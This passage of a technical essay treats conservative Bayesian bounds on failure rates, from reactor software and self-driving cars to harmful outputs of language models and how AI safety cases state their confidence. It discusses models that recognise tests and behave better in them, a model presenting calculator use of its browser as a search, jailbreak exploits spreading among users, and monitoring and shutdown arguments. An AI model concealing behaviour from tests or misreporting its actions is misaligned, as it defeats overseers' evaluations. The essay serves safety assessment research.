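| 90.2% chance of surviving the next 500 | 4,602 | 49,322 | 41,140 | 42,247 |
| 82.2% chance of surviving the next 1,000 | 4,602 | 51,882 | 43,119 | 44,174 |

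The worst-case prior needs roughly ten times as many demands as the uniform prior. For the figure of 46,861, their equations put the pivot at a pfd of about 1 in 4,200, where the worst-case prior places 99.99% of its probability. The uniform prior spreads that much probability over every pfd from 1 in 10,000 to 1. A few thousand failure-free demands rule out most of that range, but they are only weak evidence against a pfd of 1 in 4,200.

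These numbers also reflect a very pessimistic prior. An assessor who copies the uniform prior's interval probabilities believes there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000. Few regulators would let a product reach final testing on that basis. The tenfold increase shows how much the assumption of an even spread contributed to the original result, but it does not generalize to every use of the method.

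### One failure

If one demand in the test fails, supporting the claim about the next 46 demands takes 9,229 test demands in total under the uniform prior, and between 52,320 and 62,567 in the worst case. The worst-case figures exist only because the assessor specified three intervals. With two intervals, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of future survival to zero, no matter how many demands succeed.

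For example, an assessor might give 90% probability to pfds up to 1 in 10,000 and 10% to higher ones. The worst prior consistent with these beliefs puts the 90% at a pfd of exactly zero. A system with that pfd can't fail, so the observed failure rules it out. Only the 10% remains, and it can all be arbitrarily close to a pfd of 1. Thousands of successes would normally make such a high pfd very improbable by shifting probability to lower pfds, but the failure has already ruled out the only lower pfd in this prior.

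A middle interval, such as 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, prevents this. The probability assigned to that interval can't shift to a failure rate of zero or one, so even after a failure, successes can still support the belief that the system is fairly reliable. The assessor therefore needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. The interval must also be low enough to support the claim. For the 99% claim about 46 demands, if the interval's upper end exceeds about 2.2 in 10,000, no number of further successes will be enough after a failure.

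Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find a result of zero too conservative. They call this reaction "misguided", since the method only shows what the stated beliefs don't rule out. They are right, but an assessor who adds a middle interval after seeing a failure is choosing the prior to rescue the claim. Assessors should therefore record all three beliefs before the test begins.

### Software that may have no faults

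The floor of 1 in 2,000 in Bishop and colleagues' example disappears if the assessor can give some probability to a pfd of exactly zero. If the assessor is still 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 2,000 but also believes there is a 90% chance of no faults, the worst-case failure probability after 1,000 failure-free demands is about 1 in 31,000, and it keeps falling as testing continues. Without the extra belief, it would still be about 1 in 2,000.

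Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this kind of belief easier to defend than a claim about a tiny pfd. If a program does something simple and its developers have formally verified parts of it, they may have got it completely right. An engineer who admits a program is too complex to be correct has a harder time explaining why it should fail only once in a billion demands.

A probability of fault-freeness is also useful because the assurance it gives doesn't shrink as the number of demands grows. To be 90% sure that a system will survive 10,000 demands, an assessor would have to show that its pfd is at most about 1 in 100,000. A 90% probability that the system has no faults gives at least that much assurance for 10,000 demands or any larger number.

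Strigini and Povyakalo combined this belief with a record of failure-free operation. Let *P* be the prior probability of no faults. They show that the worst prior puts the rest of the probability at a single pfd. If software with that pfd had a chance *s* of surviving the past period, it has the same chance of surviving another period of equal length. The probability of surviving the second period, given the first, is then

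[*P* + (1 − *P*)*s*²] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*s*].

For *P* = 0.5, this reaches its lowest value, 83%, when *s* is about 0.41. For *P* = 0.9, the lowest value is 97%. So a car maker that believed its cars had a 50% chance of being fault-free, and whose fleet then ran for a year without a failure, could claim at least an 83% chance of another such year with a fleet of the same size. Under the flat prior over failure rates that Littlewood and Strigini considered, that chance was only 50%. The worst-case figure falls for longer future periods, but never below *P*.

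The same belief helps with backup systems. Some plants have two protection channels, either of which can shut the plant down, but an engineer can't just multiply their pfds, because the failures may not be independent. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) describe a solution proposed by Littlewood and John Rushby. If the second channel is simple enough that it may have no faults, the engineer can multiply the first channel's pfd by the probability that the second has a fault. With a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance of a fault, the probability that both channels fail on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000. This is cautious because it assumes that a faulty second channel fails whenever the first one does. The method does require that, once those two probabilities are known, whether the first channel fails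 is independent of whether the second has a fault.

The probability of fault-freeness is much harder to establish. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that nobody can know for certain that earlier products had no faults, only that they ran for a long time without showing any. Testing the new product hardly helps. Zhao and colleagues considered an assessor with a 50% prior probability of no faults and 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. After 10,000 clean demands, the worst-case probability of no faults is 50.5%, and even an infinite test would not raise it further. A clean run can't distinguish a program with no faults from one with an extremely small pfd. The difference hardly matters for predicting future survival, so the car maker's calculation still works.

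Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test whether confidence in fault-freeness based on compliance with standards leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation. He noted that safety-critical software should have no faults after construction and no failures in use, so researchers can't evaluate a standard just by counting how many faults or failures it prevents.

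### Autonomous vehicles: 69 million miles or 476 million

Zhao and colleagues (2020) apply the method to self-driving cars, where the unknown quantity is the probability of a fatality per mile. For human drivers in the United States, that probability was 1.09 in 100 million in 2013. A widely cited RAND Corporation study had calculated, using a frequentist method, that self-driving cars must travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe.

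Zhao and colleagues supposed that the manufacturer aimed to make its vehicles a hundred times safer than human drivers. The assessor's main belief is the prior probability that the manufacturer has achieved this. If that probability is 90%, the worst case requires 69 million fatality-free miles. The requirement rises to about 273 million miles at 50%, which is almost the same as RAND's figure, and to 476 million at 10%.

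The saving at 90% requires the assessor to have good reason to be 90% sure, before any road testing, that the cars are a hundred times safer than people. Zhao and colleagues don't think machine learning can provide this confidence, because engineers can't yet prove that a learned driving system is correct. They look instead to simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They admit that more work is needed on how to support such strong beliefs. They also don't accept that the cars are safe because human safety drivers take over less often, partly because drivers may become less alert as the car improves.

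The method looks more practical for modest targets. For a vehicle in a restricted industrial or agricultural setting, the goal might be at most one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim at most one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough for 95% confidence in the claim.

A single fatality changes the results, as a single failure did for on-demand software. Supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death takes 1.15 billion miles under the uniform prior and 3.88 billion under the worst-case prior with 90% prior belief. The worst-case requirement is finite only because the assessor also stated a lower limit on the fatality rate, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a motorway. This limit plays the same role as the middle interval. The worst-case prior puts the 90% at the limit,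 where a death is least likely. Raising the limit to 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles, and lowering it to 10⁻¹⁸ would increase it to about 5.6 billion.

Zhao and colleagues also considered a software update, or a move to a new city, after 69 million fatality-free miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no further testing to support the original claim. With 99% confidence, it needs 19 million more miles. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because the old version started with a 90% prior belief in its favour and the new one has only the 80% belief that it is no worse. The calculation should also include any direct evidence for the new version, such as fresh verification of its safety subsystem.

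### The worst prior depends on the claim

No single prior is the worst for every claim in a safety case, and assuming otherwise can be dangerous. The reactor system discussed earlier, with *t* = 0.5 and 4,602 clean demands, is an example.

The worst prior for confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000 puts the doubtful half just above 1 in 1,000. Confidence is then 98.4%, and the expected pfd is about 1 in 8,800. The worst prior for the expected pfd puts the doubtful half at about 3.8 in 10,000, because systems with that pfd are much more likely to have survived the test. This raises the expected pfd to about 1 in 6,200. But an analyst who used this second prior to check that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000 would be 100% confident of it, because the prior gives no probability to a higher pfd.

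Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in both directions for self-driving cars, and note that using one claim's worst-case prior for another claim always errs towards optimism. By definition, that prior can't give a more pessimistic result for the second claim than the second claim's own worst-case prior. Bishop and colleagues similarly warn that the worst case for *m* future demands needs a separate calculation, because an analyst can't get it by raising the worst-case success probability for one demand to the power *m*.

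It is also unsafe to rely on a prior just because it looks pessimistic, as Lavine's example showed. Strigini and Povyakalo give an extreme case in which the assessor believes that the software either has no faults or fails on every demand, so a single success makes the assessor certain that it has no faults.

### Are point masses too unrealistic to matter?

In the 2015 paper, Zhao and colleagues object to their own method on the grounds that no engineer believes a pfd has a large chance of being exactly 0.001. They think it reasonable to give a program a 50% chance of being fault-free, but not a 20% chance of having a pfd of exactly 0.1234. They allow exceptions where the assessor knows of a specific hazard, such as the "leap seconds" that have upset some systems' clocks. Otherwise, they recommend removing unreasonable priors from the set before the test results arrive.

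In the example where 10,000 failure-free demands left the worst-case probability of no faults at 50.5%, requiring the non-zero pfds to follow a smooth beta curve barely changed the result. It rose to 78% only after also excluding U-shaped beta curves, which concentrate probability near 0 and 1. The improvement therefore came from assuming that extremely small non-zero pfds are not especially likely. An assessor who wants to claim the 78% has to defend that assumption with evidence about the software.

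In the reactor example too, confidence depends on how much probability the prior puts slightly above the claimed bound, and a smooth prior can put plenty there. With *t* = 0.1, the worst prior puts the other 90% just above 1 in 1,000, and confidence is 88%. Spreading that 90% evenly between 1 and 1.2 in 1,000 removes the spike but raises confidence only to 91%. Spreading it evenly over all pfds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 raises confidence to 99.997%.

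Salako and Muhammad are therefore right to reply that the spikes are not the assessor's beliefs, but assessors need not accept a worst case that contradicts what they know. An assessor who finds the worst case implausible can state why and add the reason as a constraint. If the evidence justifies putting at most 1% of the prior probability between 1 and 2 in 1,000, the worst-case confidence in the reactor example rises from 88% to 99.7%, with no assumption about the shape of the prior.

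## How far can tests of an AI model support a bound?

For a language model, the counterpart of a pfd is the chance that one randomly chosen use produces a harmful output. Suppose testers draw 10,000 prompts at random from the uses they expect, run the model once on each, and find no harmful outputs. The developer expects 100 million uses. The table shows what this record implies under the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior and a more optimistic beta prior.

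| Prior | Posterior mean | Expected harmful outputs in 100 million uses | Chance of no harmful output at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Beta (0.01, 1) | 1 in a million | 100 | 91% |

An assessor with the uniform prior would need about a million clean runs to reach the expected total that the optimistic prior gives after 10,000.

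The optimistic prior is hard to defend. Before any testing, it gives 91% probability to a rate below 1 in 10,000 and 50% to a rate below 10⁻³⁰. Its expected total of 100 harmful outputs is also a poor description of what would happen, because after the clean test the prior implies a 91% chance of none and a 9% chance of some, in which case they average about 1,100.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to claim less. If the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in a million and claims nothing else, the worst-case expected total after the clean test is about 490. With 50% confidence, it is about 2,900. Both figures still depend on the runs being independent and representative, and on the testers recognising every harmful output.

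### Error bars after zero failures

Many evaluators calculate error bars from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. For an observed failure rate *r* in *N* runs, the width of the interval is proportional to √[*r*(1 − *r*)/*N*]. If *r* is zero, so is the width. The 10,000 clean runs would therefore give a 95% interval from 0 to 0, even though they don't prove that the model never fails.

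Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this method on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior and the Wilson interval, a frequentist alternative, did well even on small datasets.

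Intervals based on the uniform prior can have good coverage on average and still miss the true rate when failures are very rare. In the main simulation, the success rates came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, so hardly any were close to 0 or 1. A model whose harmful-output rate is 1 in a million has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 runs without a failure. If it does, the central 95% credible interval under the uniform prior runs from 2.5 in a million to 3.7 in 10,000, which excludes the true rate. For such a model, intervals calculated this way would almost never contain the true rate. The error is cautious, because the interval is too high, and using only an upper limit would avoid it.

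Bowyer and colleagues also drew success rates from other distributions while keeping the uniform prior. Coverage was generally still at least as good as with the central limit theorem. They prefer a uniform prior because it lets the benchmark results determine the error bars. That is reasonable when the results include both successes and failures, but not when there are no failures.

### Getting more than a yes or no from each prompt

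A clean run shows only that one sampled answer was harmless. The probability that the same prompt produces a harmful answer could still be one in 50 or one in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability and use it in a four-step method to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
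2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* to forecast the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives conditions under which the upper tail follows such a line. Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using models from Anthropic. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts would be. Overall, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

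Most of these tests used the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes other wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

The method replaces a prior on the failure rate with an assumption about the shape of the tail. This is an improvement because testers can check the line against larger samples, up to the largest they can run. But ten prompts determine the line, and a rare type of prompt that isn't in the sample can't affect it. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work, so a safety case would still need its own margin for error.

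Tests that sample whole answers need many samples when harmful answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number needed by using importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as one thousandth of a failure. This method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

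Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead searched for rare prompts in stages. They started with random prompts, kept those that caused the most extreme responses, and generated similar ones, recording what fraction passed each threshold. If a tenth pass at each of four stages, the probability of passing the last threshold is 1 in 10,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced excessively long answers.

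Their random prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different distribution. They therefore warn against treating the results as failure rates in deployment. All three methods make it easier to measure a rare failure for a given set of prompts, but the testers still have to show that real users will send similar prompts.

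### Ten thousand runs that may be worth a hundred

If testers draw every prompt independently from a fixed population and start each run afresh, the outcomes are independent however the model behaves. But an evaluation set may contain groups of similar prompts. Suppose the 10,000 prompts are 100 variants of each of 100 scenarios, and the scenario alone determines whether the model does harm. The clean record provides only as much evidence as 100 independent runs. Under the uniform prior, the expected total number of harmful outputs rises from 10,000 to nearly a million.

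Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with grouped questions, such as several about the same passage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. Testers who know the groups can use such a model, or write more scenarios with fewer variants of each.

Salako and Zhao address the harder case of an assessor who suspects dependence but isn't sure of it. They use a model that J. Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters, the pfd *x* and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals *x*, the outcomes are independent, and if λ is larger, failures cluster. The chance of *n* successes in a row is

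(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹.

The first factor is the chance that the first demand succeeds, and the bracket is the chance that a success is followed by another. With λ = 0.9, failures come in streaks of ten on average, but the streaks start only about a tenth as often as independent failures would. The language model's 10,000 clean runs therefore give about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones, and the expected total under the uniform prior rises to about 100,000. With λ = 1, every outcome repeats the first, so a clean test of any length has probability 1 − *x*, and runs after the first add no information.

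The assessor supplies a complete prior for the pfd, a probability that failures cluster, and a probability that they are spread more evenly than they would be by chance. Salako and Zhao prove which joint prior for *x* and λ gives the lowest confidence in a claimed bound after a clean test. This prior puts all the probability of clustering at λ = 1 and on pfds above the bound, so bad systems pass easily. It puts the probability of evenly spread failures at λ = 0 and on pfds below the bound, so good systems pass slightly less often. The remaining probability stays on independent outcomes. The theorem requires the assessor's prior confidence in the bound to be at least the probability of evenly spread failures and at most one minus the probability of clustering.

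The example uses a target pfd of 1 in 10,000, taken from the Sizewell B plant. Three assessors have beta priors with a mean pfd of 1 in 10,000, and are initially 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets the target. Each assigns 5% probability to clustered failures and 5% to evenly spread failures. As demands without failure accumulate, worst-case confidence first rises and then falls towards zero for all three. The table applies the theorem to the assessor who starts at 63%, whose prior is Beta(1, 10,000).

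| Clean demands | Confidence if outcomes are certainly independent | Worst-case confidence with 5% doubt each way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 17% |

Almost all of the fall comes from the doubt about clustering. If the outcomes are independent, a million demands without a failure are likely only for a system with an extremely small pfd, and this prior gives such systems little probability. A system whose outcomes all repeat the first would almost certainly produce the same record, even with a pfd above the target. As the failure-free demands accumulate, the probability of clustering therefore rises from 5% until it exceeds the probability of independence.

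Taken literally, λ = 1 is absurd for a reactor protection system. Salako and Zhao interpret it more practically, as the possibility that the test demands are too easy or that the procedure for checking the results misses failures. Either fault could make a clean record almost certain, whatever the pfd. An assessor who can rule out both has good reason to reduce the 5%.

The fall to zero also depends on the prior for the pfd. If the assessor gave 50% probability to a pfd of exactly zero and kept the same prior shape for the rest, worst-case confidence would level off at about 91%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* reports that in some scenarios a record with no failures supports less confidence than one with some failures. This makes sense because a failure after a success rules out λ = 1.

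Varying the pfd prior while assuming independence would not have revealed any of this, because all three assessors would have been almost certain of the claim after 100,000 clean demands. The theorem varies λ as well as the pfd, but it still assumes that both stay constant during the test and in use.

### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. They took ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, cut each one after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade it. Their forecast for the new model was the share of replies that the grader flagged. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, and used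 the Jeffreys posterior mean so that a count of zero would not produce a forecast of zero.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

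A different default prior would not have covered this error. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 is least certain if it comes from a small sample with no observed cases. Even then, the upper end of the 95% credible interval would have been about 9 per 100,000 under the Jeffreys prior and about 13 per 100,000 under the uniform prior.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its real replies. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the test environment and the real one. If the environments had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a different system for generating replies, which they have since changed. A better test could correct this error, which would have gone undetected if they had only used a wider set of priors.

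They also set a bound on new kinds of misbehaviour without using a prior. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations, any type that occurs at least 2.86 times per 100,000 conversations would very probably appear ten times or more. An audit that finds no new type therefore supports the claim that none is that common. This requires that the audit always catches a type that appears at least ten times, and that there are no more than ten new types. Even if both assumptions hold, a type just below the limit could occur almost 2,900 times in 100 million uses.

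Rarer failures are even harder to find. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, yet it would happen about ten times in 100 million conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing for those.

### Users who look for failures

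A test on ordinary prompts measures how often the model fails for ordinary users. Suppose a share *a* of all uses comes from people trying to make the model fail, and they succeed with probability *q* per attempt. If the failure rate for everyone else is *p*, the overall rate is (1 − *a*)*p* + *aq*. The 10,000 clean runs are evidence only about *p*. If the assessor can show that *a* is at most 1 in 1,000 but knows nothing about *q*, attackers could cause up to 100,000 harmful outputs in 100 million uses.

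Adding *a* and *q* to the probability model makes the bound valid but too wide to support a strong claim. To narrow it, testers have to attack the AI model themselves and measure *q*. They also have to repeat their attempts, because an attacker can send the same request many times.

Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to each of five small, openly available models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. More sampling can also change how the models rank. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B at 1.6% on most likely answers, but with 10,000 samples per request it gave at least one harmful answer to fewer requests (63.9%).

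An attack test with a stated method and number of attempts can support a bound for attackers who use that method. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues can extend the bound to more attempts if the attackers' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The researchers did not study attackers who change their approach in response to the model's replies. A prior over *q* estimated from old attacks cannot account for a better attack invented later, so the safety case has to state which attacks its bound covers.

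### One exploit, a million uses

Suppose a particular phrase always makes the model produce a harmful output, but only 1 in 10 million ordinary prompts contains it. The 10,000 test runs have a 0.1% chance of including the phrase, yet it would cause about ten harmful outputs in 100 million ordinary uses. If someone posts the phrase online and 1% of later prompts include it, the same number of uses would produce about a million harmful outputs.

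The original estimate of 1 in 10 million could have been exactly right when the testers made it. Varying the prior can't help because publishing the phrase changes the mix of prompts. The Klotz model doesn't help either, because its clustering makes the number of failures less predictable without changing the average, and a published exploit raises the average. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the model can't represent failure rates that change over time.

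Williams and colleagues found that for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes in what users asked, and some from changes that OpenAI made to the models' instructions during deployment. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An exploit may therefore spread in a form that works much better than the version the testers tried.

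Testing before release can find some exploits for the developer to fix, but it can't show how many people will copy one that the testers missed. An assessor who wants to bound the total number of harmful outputs therefore needs evidence about how the operator responds to exploits after release. If monitoring reliably blocks a new exploit within 1,000 uses, for example, each exploit causes at most 1,000 harmful outputs. The argument then depends on how well the monitoring works and how many exploits users will find.

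### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them can have a clean record and a high failure rate in use. This is close to the λ = 1 case, since one common cause would make every test run succeed. Suppose an assessor assigns 5% probability to the model hiding its harmful behaviour in every test, and uses the uniform prior if it doesn't. After 10,000 clean runs, the 5% rises to 99.8%, because under the uniform prior a model that hides nothing was very unlikely to have a clean record. With the optimistic beta prior in place of the uniform one, it rises only to 5.5%. The assessor can't tell from the record which figure is closer to the truth, because a model that hides its behaviour would pass any number of such tests.

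Including this possibility in the model therefore shows the problem but doesn't solve it. A less recognisable test could help more. Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether its records came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports that 5.1% of conversations replayed with new replies were classified as tests.

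A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so the researchers also looked for statements in GPT-5.2's written reasoning that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. A monitoring model judged that this reasoning affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in the conventional alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

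Replaying real conversations removes most of the known cues, but a model could still recognise the difference between a test and real use without writing this down. The graders for deceptive behaviour also rely on the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly. When a new model can do things that no earlier user could have asked for, there are no earlier conversations to replay that would test them.

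### A new version with an old record

Developers replace their models often, and a new version starts with no record of its own. The old version's record counts only as far as the assessor can argue that the new one is no worse, as in the earlier example of the self-driving car's software update.

An earlier model's misbehaviour rates are often a fair guide to its successor's. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The old rates predicted well because many hardly changed.

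Across three releases and nine categories of prohibited content, 13 of 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and eight of those 13 increased. The largest increase was in extremist content, which rose from 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The exact factor is uncertain because a rate of 0.1 is unlikely to come from more than one or two observed cases. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13 larger changes. In a separate simulation of coding work by its own staff, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

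An assessor can use a statistical model that allows for deterioration between versions to work out how much new testing is needed. Suppose the old version's long record establishes that its harmful-output rate is at most 1 in a million, and the assessor is 80% sure that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the remaining 20% of the assessor's probability is on rates just above whatever bound the developer wants to claim.

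Ten thousand clean runs of the new version raise worst-case confidence in a claim of at most 1 in 10,000 from 80% to 91%, and reaching 99% takes about 32,400 clean runs. The same ten thousand runs raise confidence in a claim of at most 1 in 100,000 only to 81%, so most of the confidence in this stricter claim still comes from the belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. A developer who had relied on that belief to claim at most 1 in 100,000 for extremist content in GPT-5.1 would have set the bound too low by a factor of two.

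## What do AI safety cases report now, and how do their doubts add up?

Besides a test record, a safety case needs arguments that the tests were relevant and that safeguards would stop whatever the tests missed. AI developers mostly state the conclusions of these arguments in words rather than numbers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. Seven carry a verbal grade such as "low" or "somewhat likely", and the other, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, is a yes-or-no claim. Similar grades appear in system cards, which are developers' accounts of a model's test results and risks, including Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) and Claude Opus 5 (2026). Anthropic (2026) also graded Claude Opus 4.8 in words, as it had Claude Opus 4.6 in a report on sabotage risk.

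OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, offers guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but not a finished safety case. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

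Researchers have also published general frameworks and templates. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues wrote the cybersecurity template that Barrett and colleagues later used to study confidence.

| Document | Conclusion or requirement | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Overall risk is "very low but not negligible" | Verbal grade |
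| Anthropic on Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Catastrophic risks "remain low" with current mitigations | Verbal grade |
| Anthropic on Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Alignment risk is "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models | Verbal grade and comparison |
| Anthropic on Opus 5, July 2026 | No new concerning alignment properties; the earlier Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk | Comparison with a graded model |
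| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | For example, unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | Seven verbal grades, one yes-or-no claim |
| OpenAI on training, September 2026 | Developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run | Proposed requirement, with no verdict on a model |
| OpenAI on training and deployment, November 2026 | A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage | Yes-or-no decision |
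| *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024 | The system does not pose unacceptable risk | Yes-or-no claim |
| Goemans and colleagues' template | Deployment does not pose unacceptable cyber risk | Yes-or-no claim |

None of these conclusions is a probability or an interval. Williams and colleagues made numerical forecasts for OpenAI, but these estimate how often particular failures occur, not how much confidence a whole argument deserves.

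A reader can learn from Sonnet 5's verbal grade that the risk has risen, but not whether it has risen by a tenth or tenfold. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some verdicts, including "very low" for alignment risk, are more confident than the methods warrant, because they depend on comparisons or evaluations that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. The critique does not conclude that the model is unsafe.

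METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. A reviewer can consistently do both if they have other reasons to believe the conclusion.

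Feakins and colleagues criticise the published templates from the standpoint of safety engineering. They point out that an aerospace system is safe to deploy because engineers reduced its risks throughout development, and that surviving the final tests is only one part of the argument. AI templates concentrate on whether a finished model shows dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's guidelines move closer to the aerospace approach by starting with training, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't cover deployment inside or outside the company.

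### Seven days to take a model offline

The template by Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the AI system lacks the ability to cause the harm. Its first branch is that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and its second is that the system poses no risk of novel attacks. Nobody can test a model on attacks that haven't been invented yet, so Goemans and colleagues propose watching for them after release. Feakins and colleagues object that the second branch has evidence but no argument connecting it to the claim.

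Barrett and colleagues filled in part of the branch with invented details, to see how much confidence such an argument could support. In their example, the developer claims that it would take at most seven days to detect a novel type of attack and take the AI system offline. Three smaller claims support this:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
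- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

They assessed the argument with Assurance 2.0, a method that *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends for AI. The method begins with an argument whose smaller claims together guarantee the larger one, which usually requires side-claims that state hidden assumptions. One side-claim here is that the three activities follow each other without delay. Each piece of evidence also has a side-claim, for instance that a successful test of the shutdown procedure represents what would happen in a real emergency.

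Assessors then look for defeaters, which are specific doubts about any part of the argument. A defeater of the shutdown test might be that executives would not follow the procedure under commercial pressure. The developer has to refute each defeater or accept it openly as a residual risk. Until then, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

Assurance 2.0 also separates the weight of the evidence from the assessor's prior belief. Evidence that raises confidence in a claim from 90% to 95% contributes five percentage points, while evidence that raises it from 50% to 95% contributes 45. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the final 95%.

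### Fifty answers from one language model

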